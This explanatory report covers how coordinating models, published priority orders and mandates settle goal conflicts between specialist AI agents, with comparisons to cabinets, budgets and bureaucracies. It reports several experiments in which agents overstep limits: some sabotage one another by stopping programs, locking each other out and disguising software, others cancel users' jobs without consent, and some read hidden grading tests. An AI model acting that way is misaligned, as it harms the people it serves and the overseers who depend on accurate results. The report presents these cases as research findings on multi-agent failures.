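# Resolving goal conflicts between specialised AI agents under a coordinating model

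## Specialist agents, their mandates and the kinds of conflict between them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Some systems put several agents under one model, the coordinator (engineers often say "orchestrator"), which assigns them work and settles disputes between them. The agents under it are specialists, each with one function and one goal, such as finding security faults or holding down costs. A specialist's mandate sets out what it must achieve, what it may decide alone and what it may block. The whole system acts for a principal, the person or body whose priorities count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in nearly the same way, for the individual or group an agent acts on behalf of.

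Mandates can conflict even when every agent does its job well. For example, an agent with a security goal will favour a delay that an agent with a sales goal opposes. If the coordinator decides between them, it needs a basis for preferring one goal to the other, ideally one that comes from the principal. But the coordinator is also a trained model with leanings of its own, and it can base its ruling on them without anyone noticing.

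### How a coordinator and its specialists work

Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes the common arrangement, in which a coordinator splits a task into parts and sends each part to a specialist with instructions. Each specialist works in its own context (the instructions, documents, tool results and earlier messages a model has available when it produces an answer) and returns a short result. The coordinator then combines the results into one answer or decision. In one of the guide's examples, a customer-support agent needs information about an order. A separate agent reads the order history, which runs to more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Like that support agent, a coordinator settling a dispute usually works from summaries.

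One of Anthropic's reasons for using specialists is that some instructions work badly together in a single model. A compliance checker, for example, should follow rules rigidly, while a brainstorming agent needs latitude. Separate agents behave more consistently in each role, but the two sets of instructions are still in tension. A single model would have settled that tension unseen, whereas with separate agents it appears in messages that somebody can read.

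Systems differ in which agents may send those messages. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, offers subagents, which return a result to the agent that called them, and agent teams, whose members write to each other directly and share a task list. With subagents, most disputes reach the coordinator because it manages all the work. Team members can settle a dispute among themselves without informing the coordinator.

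Specialists also do not always follow the plan they receive, so a coordinator cannot assume that its decisions will be carried out. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents for running buildings, found that specialists followed the coordinator's plan in 82.7% of 2,650 test cases. They followed it more often (86.6%) when they ran on a smaller model than the coordinator, and less often when they ran on a larger one. Accuracy was between 2.2% and 37.5% lower when specialists departed from the plan. Harder cases might produce both the departures and the errors, so these figures do not prove that following the plan is always better. The plans also concerned which tools to use, a much less contentious matter than whose goal should prevail.

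Systems of this kind are less common in business than the amount of research might suggest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reported that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents by mid-2026. It drew on interviews with firms in insurance, finance and online retail, among others. Coding tools were the main exception, since they routinely start worker agents under a lead agent. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation use explicit protocols to connect different agents across several business functions, although vendors already sell coordinators for that purpose. Much of the evidence on disputes between specialist agents therefore comes from laboratories and simulations.

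### A release decision with three specialists

Suppose a software company has almost finished a new version of its product, and a coordinator must recommend a release date. Three specialists, for sales, security and cost, each score three options from 0 to 100 by how well the option serves the specialist's own mandate.

| Option | Sales | Security | Cost |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| A: ship now | 100 | 10 | 60 |
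| B: ship in two weeks with the main faults fixed | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| C: ship in eight weeks after a full audit | 15 | 100 | 40 |

The sales and cost agents both rank A first, though cost does so only by a small margin. The security agent ranks C first, and none of the three ranks B first or last. The table doesn't show how much the company values each criterion, or whether ten points of security are worth ten points of sales. A real coordinator would also have to check that the agents scored honestly and on comparable scales, which is assumed here.

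### Telling a goal conflict from other disputes

Two agents have a goal conflict when no available option fully serves both their mandates, even if all the agents agree on the facts. Many disputes between agents resemble goal conflicts but are of another kind and easier to resolve. Asking one question for each kind is usually enough to tell them apart.

| Kind of dispute | Test question | How it might arise over the release |
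| :- | :- | :- |
| Factual disagreement | Would the dispute end if both specialists had the same evidence? | Security expects an attack within a month of release; sales thinks one unlikely |
| Collision over a shared resource | Would it end if there were enough of the resource for both? | Two specialists need the only test server on the same day |
| Unclear instruction | Are they working from different readings of the same words? | The company asked for release "soon", which sales reads as days and security as this quarter |
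| Dispute over responsibility | Do they differ only over who may decide or act? | Sales and security each claim the final word on the date |
| Goal conflict | With the facts agreed, does every available option still fall short on one of the mandates? | The choice between A, B and C |

When agents conflict, it may help to check first whether they disagree about the facts. Homola and Patkos (2014), in *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, studied "ambient intelligence", meaning rooms and buildings full of sensors and software agents. They count a dispute as a goal conflict only if the agents' models of the world are compatible. They rank disputes from lowest to highest as those over sensor readings, beliefs about the situation, goals and actions, and conjecture that settling the lower ones prevents many of the higher ones. For example, two agents that disagree about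 which room a person is in will naturally pursue different goals. The conjecture is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019) formalises a similar idea for road traffic. Some conflicts exist only in the agents' beliefs, and they end once the vehicles share what each has observed, intends or wants.

In practice, a single score can mix facts and goals. The security agent's score of 10 for shipping now combines an estimate of how likely an attack is with a judgement of how badly an attack would damage what the agent is meant to protect. More evidence can change the estimate without changing the judgement. A coordinator that receives only the score cannot tell which of the two is causing the disagreement.

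A system can settle collisions over resources by accident. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, a 2026 study of simulated spaces, points out that several requests for one object may each be valid yet impossible to grant together. If the software commits to responses in the order they arrive, the order changes who gets access, even though no agent's intentions have changed. Refusing every contested request removes that effect but may also stop useful work. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) adapts a more deliberate approach from power grids for language models. Agents submit the settings they want for shared devices, with written reasons if they have them, to a common pipeline that fixes the final values before anything reaches the equipment. If the resource is fixed and no schedule satisfies both parties, however, the collision has become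 a goal conflict, and a queue would choose between the goals without making that choice explicit.

Studies don't all use "goal conflict" to mean the same thing, which matters when comparing their results. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) recorded 8,511 conflicts in trials with seven models and classed 98% of them as "goal conflicts". The agents in those trials had to divide a set of goals among themselves, so the term there means something closer to a collision over who takes which goal than a clash between mandates.

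Unclear instructions are easy to miss because each agent may find its own reading obvious. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain prose to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a structured form, the empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. The principal can clear up unclear instructions by explaining what it meant, whereas to end a goal conflict it would have to set a priority it had never set.

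Disputes over responsibility may not surface at all, because agents tend to assume that a request from another agent has approval from above, as Reid and colleagues observe. If the sales specialist tells a deployment agent to publish the new version, the deployment agent may well comply, and only afterwards does anyone ask whether sales had the authority.

Real goal conflicts can remain after these explanations are ruled out, as an example from medicine shows. *VentAgent* (2026) describes a system for ventilating patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Three specialists, for lung protection, oxygen supply and the acid-base balance of the blood, criticise each candidate plan from their own standpoint, and a "clinical coordinator" combines their criticisms into one treatment. Getting enough oxygen into the blood can work against protecting the lungs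 from the ventilator, so the specialists could prefer different settings even if they all read the monitors the same way.

In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues make a broader division between miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal, conflict, where they fail to cooperate because their goals differ, and collusion, where they cooperate although they should not, as when pricing programs keep prices high. An experiment in the report shows how specialisation alone can cause miscoordination. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on a convention of pulling over to the left, which they attributed to India. The trained pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained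 copies. Announcing one convention would have solved the problem because both drivers wanted the ambulance to get through, but a similar announcement would not reconcile sales and security agents, whose goals differ.

That report uses "conflict" in a technical sense, different from goal conflict, to mean any outcome that leaves room to make one party better off without making another worse off. None of the three release options fits that description, since moving from any one of them to another makes at least one specialist worse off. If the specialists argued for eight weeks and the company then shipped with no audit and no repairs, the outcome would fit, because shipping now would have been better for sales and cost and no worse for security. Conflict in the foundation's sense is therefore a way of handling a choice badly, whereas a goal conflict is part of the choice itself. The nearest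 equivalent to collusion under a coordinator would be two specialists inflating their scores together to defeat a third.

### Conflict resolution before language models

Much of this was familiar to computer scientists by the 1980s. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), Smith proposed a way to divide work among machines when none had enough information to solve the whole problem. A machine with a task announces it, suitable machines bid, and the announcer awards the contract and monitors the work. A machine can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. In a simulated network for tracking vehicles, managers looked for sensors spread widely over an area while sensors looked for the nearest manager, and the bidding accommodated both. Smith also warned that a single priority number is generally not enough for ranking tasks, because it works only if all machines agree on what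 is important and importance fits on one scale. In *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* (1987), Durfee and Lesser studied networks in which each machine had incomplete or outdated information about the others. The machines agreed on consistent plans where they could. When conditions changed too fast for full agreement, each formed a local plan that still allowed satisfactory cooperation.

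Katia Sycara noted that much of the early work assumed the agents shared a high-level goal, and she dropped that assumption. Sycara (1988), in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, presented PERSUADER, a program that mediated labour disputes. It used past cases and numerical estimates of how much each side valued each issue to propose ways for each side to relax its demands, and it generated arguments meant to change those valuations. In Sycara (1991), *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation*, the program negotiated separately with company and union and recast the issues when talks stalled. PERSUADER needed both sides to accept a settlement, whereas a coordinator can usually impose one. Klein (1991), in *Supporting conflict resolution in cooperative design systems*, drew on studies of human groups to argue that skill in resolving conflicts is separate from expertise in the subject matter.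 If that holds for language models, a coordinator need not know as much about security as the security specialist, but it would still need to know what the principal values, which it cannot get from skill at mediation.

### Ministries as a comparison, and its limits

Cabinets face a similar task. Article 65 of Germany's constitution gives the chancellor the power to set general policy guidelines. Within those guidelines, each minister runs a department independently and on his or her own responsibility, and the government as a body resolves differences of opinion between ministers. A finance ministry and an environment ministry have separate legal duties that can conflict, and each knows things about its field that the centre does not. The government still has to adopt one budget or one bill, just as the company in the release case has to pick one date. A coordinator differs from the German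 cabinet in that it often decides such disputes alone rather than collectively.

Reid and colleagues think that several habits of human organisations carry over to agents, among them narrow permissions for each role, audit trails, and a rule that nobody both initiates and approves an important action. These habits depend largely on structure, whereas the parts of cabinet government that depend on the people in it transfer poorly. Ministers answer to voters, have careers to protect and can resign. A chancellor can infer from a threat of resignation that an issue matters a great deal to the minister, who would lose office by carrying it out. A specialist agent risks nothing by declaring a release unacceptable, so its declaration is weaker evidence of how much the issue matters. Dismissal does not deter an agent either, and a dispute between agents can be over before a human has read the first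 message.

Specialists may also be copies of one model with different instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share blind spots and drift towards agreement, so three specialists endorsing a plan may count for much less than three independent opinions.

The largest difference is that anyone with access to a specialist's instructions can rewrite them. A German chancellor can propose that the Federal President dismiss a minister who keeps objecting, but the successor will inherit the same department and statutory duties. A developer, or a coordinator that writes its specialists' instructions, can delete the duty to object. The security specialist would then score option A higher, and the record would contain no dispute.

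## Deciding whether a coordinator is needed at all

A coordinator adds delay and expense, and it is one more model whose biases could affect the outcome. A company could instead let its specialist agents resolve their conflicts themselves, or give them a written order of priorities. Researchers have tried all three arrangements with AI agents but have seldom compared them directly.

### Three agents, one backend and no referee

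Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which nobody could settle a goal conflict. The researchers gave three copies of one model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the server's Python backend in a different language. The server needed one backend, so no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

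With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them by stopping one another's programs, locking one another out and disguising their own software. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: force, where one agent won by removing the others' access; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way out; and no settlement. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

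The 98% figure makes the outcome look somewhat better than it was. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access before all three made peace. The agents also did not always settle which language to use when they reached a truce. They often cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human, but in several episodes they picked a winner by running their own performance contest.

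The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions can cause damage when nobody resolves the conflict. It is weaker evidence for a coordinator, because the researchers ran no episodes with one. Simpler measures, such as telling the agents about each other or denying them control over each other's accounts, might have prevented much of the sabotage. A coordinator that knew only the three instructions could have stopped the fighting, but it would have had no better reason than the agents to prefer one language.

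### Titles and powers

In another experiment, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared forum and a shared store of code. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another said which teams to form, and a third made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

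Every game was bad, so their quality could hardly have shown a benefit from leadership. The differences between models were clearer. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes accepted.

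Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, looked more closely at whether calling an agent the coordinator has any effect. They ran 1,902 programming exercises with Sonnet 4.6, mostly in teams of up to eight agents. In some teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator. The other agents did not start routing their messages through it, and its team was not reliably more successful. Some agents had been reading the hidden tests used for grading, so the researchers repeated the main conditions with the tests inaccessible. Teams with and without a coordinator again did equally well. However, the title gave the agent no powers and the other agents' instructions did not mention it, so the result concerns a label more than a coordinator that can make rulings.

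In one task in that study, eight agents each owned one step of a calculation and had to agree whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed this in all ten runs but never agreed, and every run failed. The rounding convention lay on the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent owned it. A coordinator could have picked a convention, but adding a line to the specification could also have settled the question.

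Teams rarely produce a leader by themselves. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which nobody had an assigned role. In 149 of them, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates, but a single agent gave most of those instructions throughout the run in only five of the 149. In one of these five, which the researchers read closely, the leader divided up the work, set rules and settled disputes for five hours, and the team finished fourth out of ten teams of the same size.

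*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares two teams with the same roles, models and data that differed only in the manager's authority. In one team the manager could reject a colleague's work and demand a revision, up to twice per report, while in the other it could only comment. Each team wrote a business report on each of 43 laptops. A panel of five models rated the reports from the comment-only team as slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and slightly clearer. The team whose manager could demand revisions also used 51.5% more tokens.

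Before any revision, drafts from the team whose manager could demand rewrites were no worse than the other team's reports. Agachan and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the revisions, which left the reports with 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". They conclude that a manager's authority improves work that the manager can verify and harms work that it can't. Their data support only the claim about harm, because the one element that could be checked, the laptops' technical specifications, was equally accurate in both teams. The experiment gives a reason to use the power to demand rewrites sparingly, but it doesn't test the power to choose between goals, because all members of these teams had the same goal.

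### Separate agents against one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different goals. Each agent served one user, and the users competed for a limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the study compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served every user. The paper calls the single agent a "coordinator", but it has no specialists under it. The paper's "team lead", an extra agent that directs the others, is closer to a coordinating model as this report uses the term.

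The first setting was a shared computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent managing their overnight jobs, which needed more tokens than the budget allowed. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. These researchers indicated how important their jobs were through deadlines and consequences. For example, one needed results for an executive review on Monday, while another had not yet scheduled the experiment and said Friday would be fine. Paliskara and colleagues assigned each job a value based on such statements and scored each episode by the total value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible.

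Teams did much worse than the single agent. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent reached 64% of the optimum, teams whose agents could message each other reached 30%, and teams without messaging reached 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Part of the reason was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%, perhaps because none took responsibility for ranking the jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. The group therefore gained when an agent imposed a ranking, even without the authority to do so, though the users whose jobs were cancelled would presumably object.

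The researchers then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the optimum. When the instructions also told the lead to rank strictly by value per unit of resource, the team beat the single agent in scenarios with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16.

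This gain cannot all be credited to leadership, because the teams with a lead also had a clearer rule. Even in the plainest instructions, the lead was told to spend tokens where they would achieve the most and warned against equal shares, while the single agent was told only "Do your best for everyone". Leads that could only advise also helped, which suggests that much of the gain came from having an agent rank the jobs, whether or not it controlled them.

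### The leader or the stated order

The second setting separates the two more clearly. Four users each wanted a software fix accepted before a release deadline, but the machines that test changes could not handle all four in time. In one scenario, the fixes ranged from a security hole, with a public advisory due the next morning, to a formatting feature for a tutorial planned for later in the month. In some versions, Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents the release manager's ranking of the four fixes. In others, they also told the agents that the lowest-ranked fix was excluded and that its owner should stand down. They tested both kinds of version with and without a lead.

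| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| Single agent for all users, not told the order | 92% | 93% |
| Team, no lead, not told the order | 81% | 78% |
| Team told the order, no lead | 96% | 83% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last fix, no lead | 81% | 98% |
| Team and lead told the order | 76% | 83% |
| Team and lead told the order, lead drops the last fix | 97% | 97% |

*Value of the accepted fixes as a share of the best feasible plan, averaged over three scenarios.*

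The order seems to account for most of the benefit. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well as the best team with a lead. To do as well, Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to drop the last fix. In the hardest scenario, which had only one test machine, adding a lead without an order lowered the result from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. The versions that included the order ran only about five times per scenario, so chance may explain some odd results, such as Opus 5 appearing to do worse when told to drop a fix.

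The single agent did well without being told the order because it saw all four users' messages and could work the order out. It put the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of pairs. Each agent in a team began with only its own user's message, and teams got the order right for just 19% to 49% of pairs. Giving teams a general principle worked less reliably than giving them the ranking itself. When the researchers told the agents to treat the fixes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing, without giving them the ranking, Opus 5 teams rose from 65% to 81% in the hardest scenario, but Sonnet 5 teams rose only from 55% to 58%.

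*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering handbook, offers two ways to resolve conflicts between roles: a rule on which role takes precedence for each type of task, or a separate agent that only arbitrates. The merge-queue results suggest that the arbitrating agent needs a rule too. The rule must also reflect what the group is trying to achieve, because an arbitrary one can be worse than none. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, agents had to divide a set of goals, either using their own judgement or following a fixed rule that resolved clashes by the lowest index number. With all seven models, teams finished sooner when the agents used their own judgement, by an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps.

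The release manager's order also relied on human judgement, since someone had already compared the four fixes and decided which mattered most that day. A company can seldom do this in advance for every dispute, and a ranking of goals is much cruder than a ranking of particular items. In the earlier software release example, the rule "security before sales" would select the eight-week audit even if the company would have been happy with a two-week delay to fix the main faults.

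In the other two settings, a different kind of remedy worked best. One was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving and rebooking someone else. Teams of 17 to 52 agents, one per caller, often offered the urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to accept such alternatives, to act on relevant information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. With these instructions, both teams did better than the single agent, and neither had a lead.

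In the last setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had made a specific request. Across four models, the request was sent to the agent that completed the purchase in at least 94% of cases, but it was in that agent's context by the time of purchase in only 47% to 67%. Letting only a lead complete the purchase barely helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, agents honoured the request in 47.4% of reruns with a lead and 45.5% with no change. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. The main problem in this setting was that the request reached the purchasing agent too late, and a lead could miss it just as easily.

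### Strong finance ministers and agreed targets

Governments face a similar choice between a leader and agreed limits when they draw up budgets. Economists call the underlying difficulty a common-pool problem, in which taxpayers as a whole pay for programmes that mainly benefit particular groups. Suppose four ministers each represent a quarter of taxpayers, and each can propose a programme that costs 100 and gives that minister's own voters benefits worth 40. Those voters pay only 25 towards it, so each minister has a reason to propose one. If all four do, every group pays 100 in tax and receives 40 in benefits.

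Jürgen von Hagen and Mark Hallerberg studied two remedies. Under "delegation", the cabinet gives the finance minister special powers to set the terms of the budget, cut other ministers' bids and police spending during the year. Under "contracts", the governing parties negotiate spending targets for each ministry at the outset, often covering several years, and the finance minister mainly checks that ministries keep to them. Both remedies make ministers take account of the full cost of their plans, but contracts do so through a prior agreement rather than a person.

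Hallerberg and von Hagen (1999), in *Electoral Institutions, Cabinet Negotiations, and Budget Deficits in the European Union*, argue that the right remedy depends on whether one party or a coalition governs. Ministers from a single party tend to want similar things, so they risk less by handing power to the finance minister, and the prime minister can dismiss anyone who defies that minister. Targets suit coalitions better because each partner has more reason to fear that a finance minister from another party will favour that party's programmes. Coalition partners also can't easily dismiss each other's ministers, although they can threaten to leave the coalition if a partner breaks the agreement.

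The statistical evidence broadly supports both remedies. Von Hagen's *Budgeting Procedures and Fiscal Performance in the European Communities* (1992) linked more centralised budget procedures to smaller deficits and debts. Hallerberg and von Hagen later compared 15 European countries between 1981 and 1994, and found that strong finance ministers and negotiated targets were both associated with better control of deficits. However, countries choose their own procedures, and a government that already wants to limit its deficit may be more willing to adopt strict ones. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of wanting a smaller deficit.

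For AI agents, the argument about trust may be more useful than the estimates. If all the specialists serve one company, that company can appoint a coordinator, inspect its rulings and replace it. If they serve different companies, each company has reason to worry that a coordinator supplied by another will favour its owner, much as coalition partners worry about the finance minister. Limits agreed beforehand avoid some of this problem, and software can enforce many of them automatically, but they work less well in situations nobody foresaw.

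### When coordination requires a central decision

It may seem obvious that the more agents need to act in step, the stronger the case for a central decision. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, built an economic model in which this is often wrong. A firm has two divisions, say in different countries. Each must choose a product design that suits its local market, but the firm also saves money if the designs are similar. Division 1 loses profit equal to

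(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' designs and θ₁ is the design that would suit division 1's market best. The number δ measures how much it matters that the designs match. Division 2 has a corresponding loss. Each manager knows only the local market, and gives a weight of λ to the profit of the manager's own division and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ managers are impartial, and at λ = 1 they care only about their own division. Headquarters wants the highest total profit, but it has to rely on what the managers report, which it can't verify.

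If headquarters decides, it will compromise between the two markets. For division 1's design, it gives a weight of (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) to what it believes about that division's market, and the rest to what it believes about the other market. The weight is 1 when δ, the importance of matching, is zero, and falls towards one half as δ rises. A manager who favours one division will exaggerate how unusual its market is, to pull the design back towards that market. The incentive to exaggerate grows with the compromise, so reports to headquarters become less informative as coordination becomes more important.

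If the managers decide for themselves, they still exaggerate in their reports to each other, since each wants the other to move closer. But as matching becomes more important (a higher δ), the other manager already has more reason to move closer, so each gains less from exaggerating and the reports become more informative. Each manager also knows one market fully, whereas headquarters knows both only through reports.

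As a result, headquarters does better only when managers strongly favour their own divisions (λ above 17/28, or about 0.61) and it is important enough for the designs to match. If either condition fails, it is better to leave decisions to the managers.

A specialist told to pursue only one goal resembles a manager with λ close to 1. The three agents fighting over the backend had such instructions and had to end up with the same language. In the model, a central decision works better in this kind of case. Unlike a firm, a developer can change λ by rewriting the agents' instructions. The merge-queue experiment did roughly that by giving agents a general principle, to treat four fixes as one release, which helped Opus 5 teams considerably more than Sonnet 5 teams.

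Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The first is that headquarters is impartial. A real coordinator may favour one of the goals, which weakens the case for centralising. The second is that managers distort their reports whenever they benefit from it. Specialist agents that reported accurately would strengthen the case, because an impartial headquarters with accurate reports would make the best possible decision.

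### Choosing between a coordinator, a published order and neither

Specialists need neither a coordinator nor an order when they rarely affect each other's work, or when their failures have a simpler cause. If messages arrive late, the software can delay an irreversible step until the agent has read them. If agents can delete each other's work, removing that permission is likely to be easier and more reliable than asking a coordinator to restrain them. One agent could also do the whole task, at least if it can take in all the relevant information. A single agent did better than ordinary teams in most of the comparisons by Paliskara and colleagues.

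A published order works well when the principal can foresee the disputes and rank the actual items at stake. It should state what to drop when there isn't room for everything, since Sonnet 5 teams did much better once they knew which fix to drop. An order also leaves less to a model's discretion. A lead told to rank jobs by value still has to judge how valuable each one is, and its own priorities can influence that judgement. If the release manager has already ranked the jobs, anyone can compare the agents' actions with the list.

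The case for a coordinator is strongest when disputes are hard to predict, the specialists are single-minded, and a good decision depends on comparing information that no specialist has in full. It is stronger still if the best answer is likely to be a compromise that a strict priority order would miss. The coordinator then needs both the principal's priorities and the power to apply them, because leads without guidance did badly in the hardest merge-queue scenario. It does not necessarily need the power to send every specialist's work back for revision.

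Sometimes nobody can appoint a coordinator. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) considers large software projects in which agents work for people who have different goals and may not know of each other. These agents have no common principal to set an order or settle a dispute, so they have to infer each other's aims from past changes or ask directly. The owners of the shared code can at least limit what each agent may alter.

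A company with one set of specialists has more freedom and can combine an order with a coordinator. In the release case, it could publish a rule that no version ships with a known serious fault, which would prevent shipping now. The coordinator would then choose between the two-week and eight-week delays, using company-approved weights for sales, security and cost.

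## Writing mandates that limit disputes

So far, each of the three specialists in the release case has had little more than a topic as its mandate. An agent told only to look after security has to guess how much security is enough and whether it may stop a release. If the sales agent guesses differently, the two will argue over something the company could have settled with one sentence in their mandates. Better mandates can prevent many of the disputes over responsibility and shared resources that arise around the release date, though they won't make the agents favour the same date.

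A mandate should begin with the specialist's goal and how the company will measure it. Security, for example, could mean few known faults, a low chance of attack or little damage from an attack, and these measures can lead to different release dates. The mandate should then list what the specialist decides alone, such as which tests to run, and what it may veto. A veto works best when it depends on a condition that someone else can check. A security agent that can block any version it considers unsafe effectively decides the release date. Limiting its veto to versions with a known fault of a kind the company has listed leaves the date open to other considerations.

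The specialist also needs to know whom to consult and when, because it is too late to ask security about a date once sales has promised it to customers. Finally, someone has to be responsible for results that no single job produces. The eight agents that never agreed on a rounding convention had no one in that role.

### Why agencies fight over some tasks and avoid others

Anthony Downs argued in the 1960s that government bureaus compete constantly, because a bureau survives only while some influential group thinks its services are worthwhile. In *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson put more weight on autonomy. He argued that an agency fights rivals that want its central task, but also avoids tasks that would distract from it, attract new critics or require joint work with another agency. The desire for autonomy can therefore lead agencies to fight over some tasks and leave others unclaimed.

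In *Turf Wars*, Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016) retell a case that Wilson studied at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where a poor measure of performance discouraged regional offices from cooperating. The agency gave the offices money for undercover drug purchases according to their past arrests. One heroin network could run from Mexico through Detroit to Boston and New York, so several offices might hold pieces of the same case. An office that shared a lead risked losing both the credit and the money that came with it. The scheme also favoured arrests of street dealers, although most agents would have preferred bigger cases. When the agency set up task forces across regions, offices were reluctant to lend them their best people.

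Herrera and colleagues modelled this problem with two agents that can work on a project. One of them, the originator, can keep the project, hand it over or share it. An agent that works adds its productivity, θ (between 0 and 1), to the project's output and spends a fixed amount of effort. Both agents gain m for each unit of output, whoever produces it. Only one can win a prize, such as a promotion or public credit, worth β for each unit of output. An originator that keeps the project is certain to win the prize. If the two share the project and both work, the originator wins with probability (θ₁ − θ₂ + 1)/2, where θ₁ is the originator's productivity and θ₂ is the partner's. A more productive partner therefore adds more to the output but is also more likely to take the prize.

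If both would work, it follows from these payoffs that the originator gains from sharing only when

mθ₂ + (β/2)[θ₂(1 − θ₂) − θ₁(1 − θ₁)] > 0

The first term is what the originator gains from the partner's output. The second is the change in the originator's expected prize, since sharing makes the prize bigger but harder to win. Suppose θ₁ is 0.5, θ₂ is 0.9 and m is 1. With β at 5, sharing is worth 3.5 to the originator and keeping the project is worth 3. With β at 20, sharing is worth 9.8 and keeping is worth 10.5. These values leave out effort, which is the same either way. At the higher β, the originator therefore shuts out the better worker, and output falls from 1.4 to 0.5.

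The model predicts that a prize encourages both agents to work, but that a very large one can make originators withhold cooperation. Originators of middling productivity are the most likely to do so, because highly productive ones have a good chance of winning anyway and the least productive have little output to keep for themselves. In a laboratory experiment, as predicted, joint production at first rose with the prize, but further increases led middling originators to exclude their partners, and production fell considerably.

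A specialist agent has no career to advance, but a developer can create a similar incentive by scoring or training each specialist only on its own results. If the security agent gets credit only for faults it finds itself, it has a reason not to tell other agents where to look. Scoring it instead on how few serious faults remain at release, no matter which agent found the rest, removes that reason.

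It seems better to keep each specialist's goal narrow and share credit among them than to go further and tell them all to maximise the company's total profit. A shared profit goal would prevent many disputes, but each agent would then weigh sales against security privately, and the coordinator would receive three similar recommendations that don't show the trade-off.

### Exclusive and overlapping portfolios

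Giving each specialist a separate field may prevent turf disputes. Coalition governments mostly divide policy this way, but a minister with sole charge of an issue can draft bills that suit one party better than the coalition's agreement does. Klüser (2022), in *Keeping tabs through collaboration?*, proposed that coalitions guard against this by giving ministries of different parties a share in the same issue. Each party can then influence a bill while officials are still writing it.

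To test the idea, Klüser collected more than 30,000 responsibilities of ministry working units under 16 Danish, German and Dutch governments between 1995 and 2013, and sorted them into about 230 issues. He measured how much two governing parties share an issue as 1 − |r₁ − r₂|, where r₁ and r₂ are the fractions of the issue's responsibilities that each party's ministries hold. In Angela Merkel's first government, the category that covered unwanted sales calls had 13 responsibilities. Social Democratic ministries held six and Christian Democratic ministries held seven, which gives a score of 0.92. Three ministries worked on a law against such calls, and disagreement over its scope delayed it by a year.

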